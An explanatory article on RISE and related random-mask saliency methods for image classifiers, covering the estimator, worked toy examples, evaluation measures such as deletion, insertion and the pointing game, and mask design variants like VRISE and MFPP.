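# Random-mask saliency maps: RISE and the methods built on it

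## What a random-mask saliency map is

A random-mask saliency map is a picture of which parts of an image mattered to one output of an image-recognition model. To make one, a program hides random parts of the image several thousand times, runs the model on every altered copy, and works out which parts tended to be visible when the output was high. The best-known method of this kind is RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, which three researchers at Boston University published in 2018. (Researchers in data attribution and in signal processing use the same acronym for unrelated methods.)

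*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses a photograph of several sheep as an example. ResNet50, a popular image classifier that outputs a number for each class of object it can recognise, gave this photograph 26% for "sheep" and 17% for "cow", although the picture contains no cow. The RISE map for "sheep" highlights the white sheep and the map for "cow" highlights the black one, so the network had mistaken the black sheep for a cow. *RISE* suggests this may be because the training photographs included few black sheep. In another example, a photograph of two birds, the same network gave 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", and most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left.

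A saliency map is a grid of numbers, each giving how much one pixel mattered to a chosen output. The same photograph has a different map for each class. The procedure is the same whether or not the class is correct, and the wrong answers are often the ones a user most wants to examine. The map shows which part of the image mattered, but it does not separate the black sheep's colour from its outline or texture. A reader who concludes that the network relied on the animal because it is black is therefore inferring the reason, which the map does not show.

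### Why work from inputs and outputs alone

Many other ways to make a saliency map are faster, but they need access to the inside of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access, including to the weights (the numbers a network learns in training), the activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (how fast the output changes with a small change in a pixel or a weight). A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, while a white-box method uses something from inside the model. Grad-CAM, a common point of comparison for RISE, is a white-box method because it combines the activations of one layer of the network, weighted by gradients.

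A customer of a commercial service can usually see only the model's output. Someone who sends a picture to Google's Vision API gets back a list of labels, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the example in Google Cloud's documentation, a night-time street scene is labelled "Street" at 0.87, "Night" at 0.80 and "Alley" at 0.71, among others. The reply also includes a relevance figure and an identifier for each label, but nothing from inside the network. The scores are enough for RISE, but a label may drop off the list when a mask covers part of the picture, since the service returns only ten labels by default. The user then has to decide what score to record for the missing label.

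A firm that buys its model from a supplier is in much the same position. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) classify investigators of AI incidents by their access. The model's owner typically has white-box access. A company that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, which includes logs and configuration files but not weights. An outside regulator has only inputs and outputs. The company's logs are of little help in making a saliency map because they contain no gradients.

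People use the term "black box" loosely in this literature. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) points out that some methods are called black-box because they work on any differentiable network, even though they need its weights and gradients. RISE meets the stricter definition, under which the user sees no internal parameters, but it still needs a numerical score from the model for a class the user names. *UNBOX* (2026) addresses a more restrictive case, in which even the class definitions are unknown.

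Researchers who have a model's weights also have reasons to use a black-box method. The same procedure works on every architecture, including new ones. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control, because a method that reads a network's internals but does no better than RISE has not benefited from that access. The drawback is computing time, since every mask requires one run of the model.

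Casper and colleagues think that explanations made by changing inputs and watching outputs are frequently misleading about what caused a decision, and that auditors should ask for more access. Their argument leaves open what a person with only an API can still find out, and how far to trust those findings.

### The procedure

RISE takes an image, a model and the class to explain. It then goes through four steps.

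1. **Draw the masks.** Lay a coarse grid over the image, 7 squares by 7 in the original experiments. Each square is a cell. For every cell, decide at random whether it stays visible; the chance that it does is the keep probability, written *p*, which Petsiuk and colleagues set to one half. Then enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and shift it by a random number of pixels. The result is a mask, an array of values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). Repeat this a few thousand times.
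2. **Mask the image.** Multiply the image by each mask, pixel by pixel. Something has to stand in for the hidden pixels, and the name for it is the fill, or baseline image. Multiplying an ordinary image by 0 gives black. Many programs, however, subtract the dataset's mean colour from the image before the model sees it, and a mask that comes after this step turns the hidden pixels into the mean colour. A blurred copy of the image is another option.
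3. **Record the score.** Run the model on each masked image and write down a single number, usually the probability of the class in question. This number is the score.
4. **Average the masks.** Multiply each mask by its score, add up the results, and divide by the number of masks and by the keep probability. A mask that happens to leave the black sheep in view gets a high score for "cow" and so counts for more in the sum. The pixels of the black sheep are visible in most of the masks that count for a lot, and they end up with high values.

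If we ignore the soft edges of the masks, a pixel's value in the saliency map is the model's average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains.

For example, suppose an image has only four cells, the keep probability is one half, and the model's score for "cow" is 0.8 when the top-left cell is visible and 0 when it is not. Eight of the sixteen possible masks show the top-left cell, and the average score over those eight is 0.8. Each of the other three cells is also visible in eight masks, but only four of those show the top-left cell, so its average is 0.4. The finished map therefore gives positive values to three cells that have no effect on the score.

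An irrelevant pixel therefore gets roughly the model's average score over all masks, rather than zero, and the map's information is in the differences between places. The contrast is the difference in expected saliency between a relevant and an irrelevant cell, which is 0.4 here.

A program can try every mask when there are four cells, but 49 cells give 2<sup>49</sup> patterns, or about 560 trillion, even before the random shifts. RISE therefore averages over a random sample of masks instead of all of them. The original experiments used 4,000 or 8,000 masks, depending on the network. The result is a Monte Carlo estimate with random error, so two runs on the same image with fresh masks will give slightly different maps.

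### Predecessors and descendants

Hiding part of an image to see what changes was an established idea by 2018. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and plotted the probability of the correct class against the square's position. The square covers only one place at a time. If an image shows two sheep and either is enough for the answer "sheep", covering one changes the probability little, so neither stands out. Random masks will sometimes hide both. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also hides several regions at once. LIME divides the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the network's scores, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are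 the explanation. RISE fits no model and needs no superpixels, whose borders may not follow the regions the network uses.

Petsiuk and colleagues presented RISE at the British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC) in 2018. Most methods built on it keep the masks and change the score that weights them. The original paper already does this for image captions, using the probability of the next word as the score, and lists video as future work. The main successor is D-RISE, from Boston University, Adobe and the University of Virginia, which explains object detectors, models that draw a box around each object and name it. For face recognition, *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) introduces S-RISE, which weights each mask by a similarity score between faces instead of a class probability.

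### How to grade a map

Researchers have no correct saliency map of a large network to check an estimate against, so they rely on indirect measures. Three of these are very common in work on RISE.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion score and the insertion score, building on earlier work by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi. Both measures use the map only to rank pixels from most to least salient. To compute the deletion score, a program records the model's score on the whole image, then sets pixels to zero in ranked order, recording the model's score after each step, until no pixels remain. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's score against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because removing the pixels that matter should reduce the model's score quickly. If the model's score stays at 0.9 until a tenth of the pixels are gone and then drops to zero,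 the area is 0.09. If it falls in a straight line from 0.9 and reaches zero only with the last pixel, the area is 0.45.

For the insertion score, the program instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and puts the original pixels back, most salient first, until the image is whole. A higher insertion score is better, since a good ranking should restore the model's score early.

RISE explains why insertion and deletion use different fills. If pixels are restored to a plain canvas, the outline of the restored patch can look like an object. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it has fewer sharp edges. Blur works badly for deletion, however, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. These choices are sensible, but a deletion score means little unless it is compared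 with others that use the same fill. Both measures also hide pixels and record the classifier's score, much as RISE does, which probably favors this family of methods somewhat.

The pointing game is older and depends on human annotation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) devised it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare how well different maps pick out an object in a crowded scene. The experimenter names a class of object that is present in the image and finds the most salient pixel in the map for that class. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies on an object of that class, as marked by human annotators, and a miss otherwise, so it does not have to cover the whole object. The original version also counts a pixel within 15 pixels of the object as a hit, out of fairness to methods that produce very coarse maps. Accuracy is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses.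 Zhang and colleagues compute it for each class and average the results, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The pointing game tests whether a map matches people's judgement of where the object is, so it can penalise a map that is right about the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, an accurate map may put its highest value on the road, which the pointing game counts as a miss. The game also covers only classes that are present in the picture. The map for "cow" in the photograph of the sheep could not be scored, because the photograph contains no cow.

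## From masked scores to a map: the estimator

Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the model's expected score given that the pixel is visible. RISE's last step uses a formula that rearranges this definition so that every run of the model contributes to the importance of every pixel.

### Deriving the formula

Let *I* be the image, *M* a random mask and λ one pixel. Assume for now that masks have hard edges, so that *M*(λ) is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, so *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) is the model's score on the masked image. The importance of the pixel is

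*S*(λ) = E( *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) | *M*(λ) = 1 )

where E means the expected value and the vertical bar means "given that". An expected value is a sum over all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability P. The outcomes here are the possible masks *m*:

*S*(λ) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *f*(*I* ⊙ *m*) · P( *M* = *m* | *M*(λ) = 1 )

A conditional probability is the probability of both things together, divided by the probability of the condition. The divisor is the same for every mask, so it can stand in front of the sum:

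*S*(λ) = 1 / P( *M*(λ) = 1 ) · Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *f*(*I* ⊙ *m*) · P( *M* = *m* and *M*(λ) = 1 )

If the mask *m* shows the pixel, the second condition adds nothing and the joint probability is simply P(*M* = *m*). If *m* hides the pixel, the joint probability is zero. Multiplying P(*M* = *m*) by *m*(λ), which is 1 or 0, covers both cases:

*S*(λ) = 1 / P( *M*(λ) = 1 ) · Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *f*(*I* ⊙ *m*) · *m*(λ) · P( *M* = *m* )

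The sum now runs over all masks, whichever pixel is in question, so one set of masks serves the whole image. Since *M*(λ) is always 0 or 1, the probability that it equals 1 is also its expected value, E(*M*(λ)), which is the keep probability *p*. The last step replaces the sum over all masks with an average over *N* random ones, *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>*N*</sub>:

*S*(λ) ≈ 1 / ( *N* · E(*M*(λ)) ) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *M*<sub>*i*</sub>(λ)

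The probability of each mask drops out because the likelier masks turn up more often in the sample.

### Four cells, and two ways to divide

Suppose the four-cell image, with its cells named A to D, now scores 0.9 when A is visible and 0.1 when it is not. Over all sixteen masks, A's exact value is 0.9, and B, C and D each get 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1.

Now suppose a program draws only four masks. The first shows A and B, the second A and C, the third B alone, and the fourth A, B and D. Their scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. For each cell, the program adds up the scores of the masks that show it. The RISE formula then divides this sum by the number of masks expected to show the cell, *N* · *p*, which is 2. A program could instead divide by the number that actually showed it, which is 3 each for A and B and 1 each for C and D.

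| Cell | Exact value | Divided by expected number | Divided by actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The RISE formula gives A a value of 1.35, which is impossible for an average of probabilities. A was visible three times instead of the expected two, and the formula does not correct for that. Dividing by the number of times A was actually visible fixes this, because the result is always an average of recorded scores. But the values for C and D are still badly wrong, because each was visible only once, together with A, and so gets A's value.

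Both versions approach the exact values as the number of masks grows. With 4,000 hard-edged masks and a keep probability of one half, a cell is visible about 2,000 times, give or take 32 (1.6%). If a model gave every masked image the same score, dividing by the actual number of times each cell was visible would produce a flat map, while the RISE formula would produce one that varies randomly by about 1.6%. But the RISE formula is simpler, since its divisor is the same for every pixel and only sets the scale of the map.

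Implementations and published formulas differ on whether to divide by *p*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) include the division in their formula for RISE in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and so does DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image*, part of an open-source explanation toolkit. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* and the formula in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* divide only by the number of masks, which would give 0.45 for A and 0.25 for the rest on the four-cell image. The order of the pixels does not change, but a threshold chosen for one scale will not suit the other.

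### The value of an irrelevant pixel

The irrelevant cells get 0.5 here, compared with 0.4 when the scores were 0.8 and 0, even though the relevant cell's effect and the contrast are the same in both cases. The offset depends on the model's average score, and therefore on what else is in the image.

A linear model adds a fixed contribution from each feature to a constant. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), which applies RISE to concepts inside a network instead of pixels, gives a simple formula for RISE values in such a model when *p* = ½. A feature's value is the constant, plus half the sum of all the contributions, plus half the feature's own contribution. Only the last term differs between features. The four-cell model is linear, with a constant of 0.1, a contribution of 0.8 from A and none from the other cells, so A's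 value is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9 and every other cell's is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

The offset can differ so much between images that the values in their maps do not overlap. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows RISE maps of two traffic signs, one with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and the other from 0.375 to 0.550. The lowest value in the second map is about sixteen times the highest in the first, so no single threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both.

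Debiased RISE subtracts the expected score when the pixel is hidden from the expected score when it is visible. In the four-cell example, A gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the other cells get 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. (At *p* = ½ this difference is the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory.) The program needs only a small change, replacing *M*<sub>*i*</sub>(λ) / *p* in the RISE formula with (*M*<sub>*i*</sub>(λ) − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). A mask that hides the pixel now subtracts from the pixel's saliency. The XAITK toolkit's version of RISE, *RISEStack*, uses the debiased form by default.

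The debiased map can be computed by subtracting the average score from the original map and dividing the result by 1 − *p*. This holds for a sample of masks as well as for the full set. Debiasing therefore doesn't change the ranking of pixels, so the deletion and insertion scores and the pointing game result also stay the same. It makes a map easier to read, because zero and the sign now have a meaning, but it doesn't remove any noise.

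Hatakeyama and colleagues prove that a pixel gets exactly zero if hiding it never changes the score. Their proof does not support their further suggestion that a value near zero means a pixel has almost no effect. Suppose the score is 0.9 when exactly one of two cells is visible and 0.1 when both or neither are. At *p* = ½, revealing either cell raises the score by 0.8 half the time and lowers it by 0.8 the other half, so both cells get zero even though the score depends only on them.

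### Five goldfish

An image with several copies of the same object is harder for RISE. Suppose an image contains five goldfish, each in its own cell, and the other cells are empty. The score for "goldfish" is 0.9 if at least one fish is visible and 0.1 otherwise.

A fish's cell always gets 0.9, because a fish is in view whenever that cell is visible. An empty cell gets the average score over all masks. All five fish are hidden with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>, so this average is 0.9 − 0.8 · (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>, and the contrast is 0.8 · (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>.

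| Keep probability | Fish cell | Empty cell | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.900 | 0.766 | 0.134 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.428 | 0.472 |

At *p* = ½, only about one mask in 32 hides all five fish, so nearly every mask scores 0.9 and the scores contain little information about where the fish are. With a single fish the contrast would be 0.4, sixteen times as large. Debiasing sets the empty cells to zero but does not solve this problem. A fish's cell still gets only 0.05, because when that fish is hidden, at least one of the other four is usually visible and keeps the score at 0.9.

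The model is the same in every row of the table, yet the same picture gets a nearly flat map at one keep probability and a clear one at another. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and the distribution of the masks is one of those assumptions for RISE.

A real classifier recognises some fish more confidently than others, and it may need more than one cell to recognise a fish. In the master's thesis *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) drew cells by hand on a photograph so that each fish had its own. The fish that the classifier recognised most confidently had the highest saliency values. When an extra boundary cut through the most salient fish, another fish became the most salient.

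### Soft edges

The derivation assumed hard edges, but real RISE masks have soft edges that leave many pixels partly dimmed, and few masks show a given pixel in full. The formula still averages the scores, but it weights each one by how much of the pixel's brightness the mask preserves, so a mask that dims the pixel to 0.3 of its brightness gets 0.3 times the weight of one that shows it fully. The result is therefore only approximately the expected score given that the pixel is visible.

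Soft edges also lower the contrast. If a feature is one pixel in size and the score rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.9 with that pixel's brightness, hard-edged masks with *p* = ½ give the pixel a value of 0.9 against a background of 0.5. With RISE's blending and random shifts, the pixel gets about 0.68, because many of the masks that count towards its value show it only partly. The contrast falls from 0.4 to about 0.18. The brightness of nearby pixels tends to rise and fall with that of the relevant pixel, so they get values in between, which makes the map smooth.

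A classifier's response to brightness is probably not linear. Sakowicz dimmed 50 ImageNet photographs uniformly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough to make the correct class the top answer for 90% of them. A pixel at 0.4 may therefore give the model almost as much information as a fully visible one, although the formula gives it less than half the weight. The model can also use more of the picture than the keep probability suggests. These figures are only a rough guide to how much more, because uniform dimming differs somewhat from a mask with dark and bright patches.

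### Evidence for a rival class

Many image classifiers end in a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of the network's raw score for each class, called a logit, then divides each result by their sum to give probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "dog" can fall because the logit for "cat" has risen, even if the logit for "dog" hasn't changed. *ECSEL* (2026) shows that a small increase in a feature raises a class's probability exactly when it raises that class's logit by more than the average change across all classes, with each class weighted by its current probability.

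Suppose a picture has a dog in one cell, a cat in another and nothing in a third, and the model has only those two classes. The probability of "dog" is 0.9 with only the dog in view, 0.1 with only the cat, and 0.5 with both or neither. At *p* = ½, the map for "dog" is 0.7 in the dog's cell, 0.5 in the empty cell and 0.3 in the cat's cell. The cat has no effect on the logit for "dog", so if the score were the logit, the cat's cell and the empty cell would have the same value.

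A low value can therefore mean that a region supports some other class. In Hatakeyama and colleagues' debiased map for "suit", the suit is positive and the necktie is negative. ImageNet has separate classes for ties, so the necktie probably lowered the probability of "suit". Sakowicz found a less obvious case in a photograph of a bull mastiff. With a high keep probability, the dog's eyes and snout were the least salient part, although confident recognition of the breed seemed to depend on them. The eyes and snout also raised the scores for pug and Shih-Tzu, two other short-faced breeds. A reader of the map could easily conclude that the classifier did not use the dog's face.

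Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines the same choice in gradient methods and concludes that explaining the softmax output gives a contrastive explanation, which shows why the model chose this class over the others. The dog and cat example suggests that the same is true of RISE. A user who wants to know what counts as evidence for "dog", whatever else is in the picture, needs a score that does not depend on the other classes' logits. Facebook's program computes such a score by applying a sigmoid to each logit separately, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1. However, the sigmoid of a large logit is close to 1 whether or not a region is hidden, which can flatten the map.

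Some networks have no such competition between classes. The network that detected a person in the photograph of two birds cannot have used a softmax, because its scores for "bird" and "person" add up to more than 100%.

### Saliency misattribution

When a mask shows a relevant and an irrelevant region together, the formula credits the score to both, which raises the irrelevant region's value. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution. He demonstrates it with a picture that has a dog in the top cell, a cat at the bottom right and an empty cell at the bottom left. As he raises the keep probability to 0.9, the empty cell appears with the dog more often, and the difference between their values shrinks. The cat's cell is less affected because showing the cat lowers the probability of "dog".

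He considers misattribution unavoidable with random masks but expects it to diminish as the number of masks approaches infinity. Only part of it does. In the two-class example above, raising the keep probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the dog's cell from 0.7 to 0.54 and leaves the empty cell at 0.5. These are exact values over all possible masks, so sampling more masks will not widen the gap again. This part of the misattribution comes from the definition of importance. It raises every irrelevant cell by the same amount, and debiasing subtracts that amount.

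The differences between irrelevant cells fade as more masks are used, because they come from chance. In the sample of four masks, C and D got 0.9 and B got 0.63 (dividing by the actual number of masks that showed each cell), although the model ignores all three. C and D scored higher because they happened to appear only with A. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather-forecasting models, reports that the average correlation between maps from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024.

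The five-goldfish example has both low contrast and random error. The definition gives a contrast of only 0.025 at *p* = ½, and with 4,000 hard-edged masks the random error in an empty cell's value is typically about 0.014. Dividing by the actual number of masks that showed the cell would reduce this error to about 0.003, but it would not increase the contrast.

Petsiuk and colleagues show a few failures in which the map highlights the right object but has a noisy background, which they blame partly on using only a subset of the possible masks. A simple way to check for this noise is to run the method again with fresh masks. Bright patches that move between runs are sampling noise, while those that stay in place are more likely to reflect how the model responds to that part of the picture.

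## How the masks are made

The RISE formula works with any kind of random mask, but different kinds give different maps. Petsiuk and colleagues make their masks from a small grid of random zeros and ones. Later methods change the number of cells, their shape, or what happens to the pixels they cover.

### From 49 cells to 50,176 pixels

The classifiers in the original experiments take images of 224 by 224 pixels. To make a mask for them, a program enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to 256 by 256 pixels and crops a 224 by 224 window from it. The window starts at random distances from the top and left edges, each up to 32 pixels.

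The program enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation. Each pixel gets an average of the four nearest cells' values, weighted towards the cells whose centres are closest. A visible cell surrounded by hidden ones becomes a spot that is fully visible only at its centre and fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. The weights add up to 1, so every pixel's expected value is still *p*. Seven cells cover 256 pixels, so each is about 37 pixels wide, and the window covers just over six of them in each direction.

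Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not hiding or showing each pixel independently, which would be simpler. First, scattered changes to single pixels can act like an adversarial attack, in which a tiny alteration of the image causes a large change in the score. Second, there would be 2<sup>50,176</sup> possible masks instead of 2<sup>49</sup>, and they expect a larger space to need more samples. The random error of an average depends on how many scores go into it and how much they vary, not on how many masks are possible. But a single pixel has almost no effect on the score, so that effect would be lost in the random error. Sakowicz suggests that a classifier can also fill in the gaps when the hidden pixels are scattered singly, so a mask that hides half the pixels may hide no useful information.

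Smooth interpolation also avoids sharp edges, which a classifier might mistake for part of an object. However, *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise*, an open-source version of D-RISE, enlarges the grid by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps the edges sharp. According to a comment in the code, the choice of interpolation makes a big difference to the saliency maps.

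The random crop varies the position of the cell borders from mask to mask. Without it, the borders would always fall in the same places, and Sakowicz shows an example in which the grid lines are visible in the finished map even though the masks have soft edges.

### Grid size and keep probability

The size of the cells limits how much detail a map can show. Sakowicz found that grids with fewer than six cells a side quickly give stable but coarse maps. Above twelve cells a side, the maps were noisy unless he used more than 10,000 masks. Petsiuk and colleagues made most of their D-RISE maps with 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid and a few on a 30 by 30 grid. They report that the finer maps have more "speckles" because a finer grid needs more masks.

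For example, suppose the score is a sum of separate contributions from the cells, and each cell is split into four equal parts. Each part contributes a quarter as much as the whole cell did, so the contrast falls to a quarter of what it was, but the standard deviation of the scores only halves. The contrast is therefore half as large relative to the random error, and it takes four times as many masks to make up the difference.

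The best keep probability depends on how much of the object the classifier has to see. In the five-goldfish example, one fish was enough, and a low keep probability gave the clearest map. If the classifier has to see the whole object, a higher keep probability works better. Suppose an object covers four cells, and the score is 0.9 when all four are visible and 0.1 otherwise. The contrast is then 0.8 · *p*<sup>3</sup> · (1 − *p*), which is 0.05 at *p* = ½ and less than 0.001 at *p* = 0.1, where only one mask in 10,000 shows the whole object. Smaller cells lower the contrast further, because the same object covers more of them.

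Sakowicz tested several combinations on 200 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50 and 4,000 masks for each map. These are his results for ordinary square cells:

| Grid | Keep probability | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.25 | 0.1120 | 0.6295 | 77.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.5 | 0.1257 | 0.6284 | 71.3% |
| 7 × 7 | 0.25 | 0.0939 | 0.6476 | 88.7% |
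| 7 × 7 | 0.5 | 0.0985 | 0.6575 | 85.4% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.25 | 0.0898 | 0.6464 | 90.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.5 | 0.0928 | 0.6611 | 85.9% |

The 4 by 4 grid did worst on every measure, while going from 7 by 7 to 9 by 9 changed little. The lower keep probability gave better deletion and pointing results on all three grids, but worse insertion scores on the two finer ones. Sakowicz recommends keeping *p* between 0.2 and 0.5. He bases this partly on a much larger search of 2,352 combinations of settings, in which *p* affected the results more than any other setting. But that search used only two photographs, which he later found were not very representative.

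Most software stays close to the original settings. Facebook's program and the Xplique toolkit from DEEL both default to a 7 by 7 grid and a probability of 0.5, and the deep-learning framework MindSpore uses a 10 by 10 grid with the same probability. But *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) runs RISE with a 6 by 6 grid and a probability of 0.1, so a mask shows fewer than four cells on average. Two papers that report results for RISE may therefore have used very different masks.

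The meaning of *p* also varies. In Facebook's program, it is the probability of hiding a cell rather than showing it. This makes no difference at 0.5, but a user who enters 0.1 to copy the settings of *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* will get masks that show 90% of the image instead of 10%.

### Choosing the keep probability automatically

If the user does not set a keep probability, DIANNA picks one for each image. It tries nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9. For each value, it makes 100 masks, runs the model on the masked images, and computes the standard deviation of each class's scores. It selects the value that produced the largest standard deviation for any class, then makes new masks for the saliency map.

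The idea is that scores that hardly vary contain little information about which cells matter. It works reasonably well on the examples above. With five goldfish, the scores vary most at *p* = 0.1, and with the object that has to be seen whole, they vary most at *p* = 0.8. Both values give more contrast than *p* = 0.5 does.

The search needs 900 runs of the model, nearly as many as the 1,000 masks that DIANNA uses by default for the map. A hundred masks are also too few to separate values with nearly equal standard deviations. In the goldfish example, the standard deviation is 0.39 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.38 at *p* = 0.2, so chance can easily determine which one is chosen, although the contrast is 0.47 at 0.1 and only 0.26 at 0.2. Because the program selects for the largest standard deviation across all classes, it may choose a value that suits "dog" when the user has asked about "cat".

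### Masks that hide everything

With few cells and a low keep probability *p*, some masks hide the whole image. The chance of this is (1 − *p*) raised to the power of the number of cells, which is about 12% for 16 cells and *p* = 0.125, and about 39% for nine cells and *p* = 0.1. A high keep probability can instead produce masks that hide nothing. At the original settings, about one mask in 280 trillion hides either everything or nothing. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* uses a 6 by 6 grid and *p* = 0.1, so about 2% of its masks hide everything, or about 135 of the 6,000 used for each map.

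Masks that hide the whole image or none of it are useless. The first kind adds zero to the saliency map and the second adds the same amount at every pixel, so neither changes the ranking of the pixels, but each mask still requires a run of the model.

Sakowicz's solution is to check the masks after drawing them and redraw any that leave nothing visible. The program can skip the check when the settings make such masks very unlikely. With 16 cells and *p* = 0.125, redrawing made the maps converge 2.5% faster on average, and it helped most when there were few masks. It also raises the average share of visible cells from 12.5% to 14.2%, which can mislead anyone comparing the results with those of unmodified RISE.

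He also tried shuffling the cells and showing the same number in every mask. This rules out useless masks, but the cells are no longer independent. If exactly two of 16 cells are visible, knowing one of them lowers the chance that any other cell is visible from 1 in 8 to 1 in 15.

### Feature slicing

A cell border that cuts through an object can lower the object's saliency, an effect that Sakowicz calls feature slicing. Suppose an object fits inside one cell, and the classifier's score is 0.9 when the whole object is visible and 0.1 otherwise. At a keep probability of *p* = 0.125, the object's cell gets a saliency of 0.9 and the background gets 0.2, a contrast of 0.7. Then suppose a border divides the object between two cells, and the score is 0.9 only when both halves are visible. When one half is visible, the other is visible one time in eight, so each half gets 0.2. The background gets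 0.11, and the contrast falls to 0.09. At *p* = ½ the same cut only halves the contrast, from 0.4 to 0.2, so slicing reduces contrast most when the keep probability is low.

Sakowicz changed the saliency map of his goldfish photograph by redrawing the mask cells by hand, while keeping the photograph and classifier the same. He used a keep probability of 0.125 and 1,000 masks per map. When he drew a cell border through the most salient fish, another fish became the most salient. He then drew a border through that one too, and the highest value moved back to a piece of the first fish. When all the maps were drawn to the same colour scale, the last one appeared to have no salient region.

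RISE's random crop reduces the problem of cell borders cutting through objects, because a border cuts a small object in some masks and misses it in others. The crop does not help with an object wider than a cell, because at least one border crosses it in every mask.

### Irregular cells

Sakowicz's own method, VRISE, replaces RISE's squares with the cells of a Voronoi mesh. It scatters points at random over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into irregular polygons. VRISE uses many meshes for each map, so it does not need random shifts. It draws the polygons at the full size of the image and softens their edges with a Gaussian blur. The user can set the softness of the edges separately from the size of the cells, which determines it in RISE.

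He compared the methods on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, using 49 cells, *p* = ½ and a blur matched as closely as possible to RISE's.

| Network | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | RISE | 0.0988 | 0.6582 | 87.3% |
| ResNet50 | VRISE | 0.0917 | 0.6659 | 86.0% |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.0880 | 0.5971 | 86.0% |
| VGG16 | VRISE | 0.0807 | 0.6043 | 84.5% |

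VRISE improved on RISE's deletion score by 7 to 8% and its insertion score by about 1%, but did slightly worse in the pointing game. Sakowicz measured the RISE scores himself, and his insertion scores are about 10% below those Petsiuk and colleagues published, for reasons he could not find. VRISE's scores can therefore be compared with his RISE scores but not with the published ones.

Irregular cells help more when the cells are large. On the 200 photographs, with 16 cells and *p* = ½, VRISE raised pointing accuracy from 71.3% to 75.9% and lowered the deletion score from 0.1257 to 0.1091. But ordinary RISE with 49 squares and the same number of masks did better still on both measures, so a user with a coarse grid gains more from switching to a finer grid than from switching to polygons.

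The strength of the blur may matter more than the shape of the cells. In the search on two photographs, Sakowicz found that blur strength influenced the improvement far more than the Voronoi cells did, and that a weaker blur than RISE's usually gave better maps. He proposes testing RISE itself with an adjustable blur, which would show whether polygons are worth using, given that they take longer to draw and that VRISE needs at least 100 meshes per map to make up for the missing shifts.

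### Shapes taken from the image

Like squares, Voronoi cells ignore the content of the image. In *MFPP*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that masks should follow it. They find that RISE works well on roughly rectangular objects but less well on other shapes and on groups of small objects of the same class. Their method divides the image into superpixels five times, into 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 fragments. Each mask hides a random selection of fragments from one of these divisions, and the method combines all the masks with the RISE formula. On a 224 × 224 image, fragments average about 1,000 pixels in the coarsest division, slightly less than a RISE cell, and about 60 in the finest.

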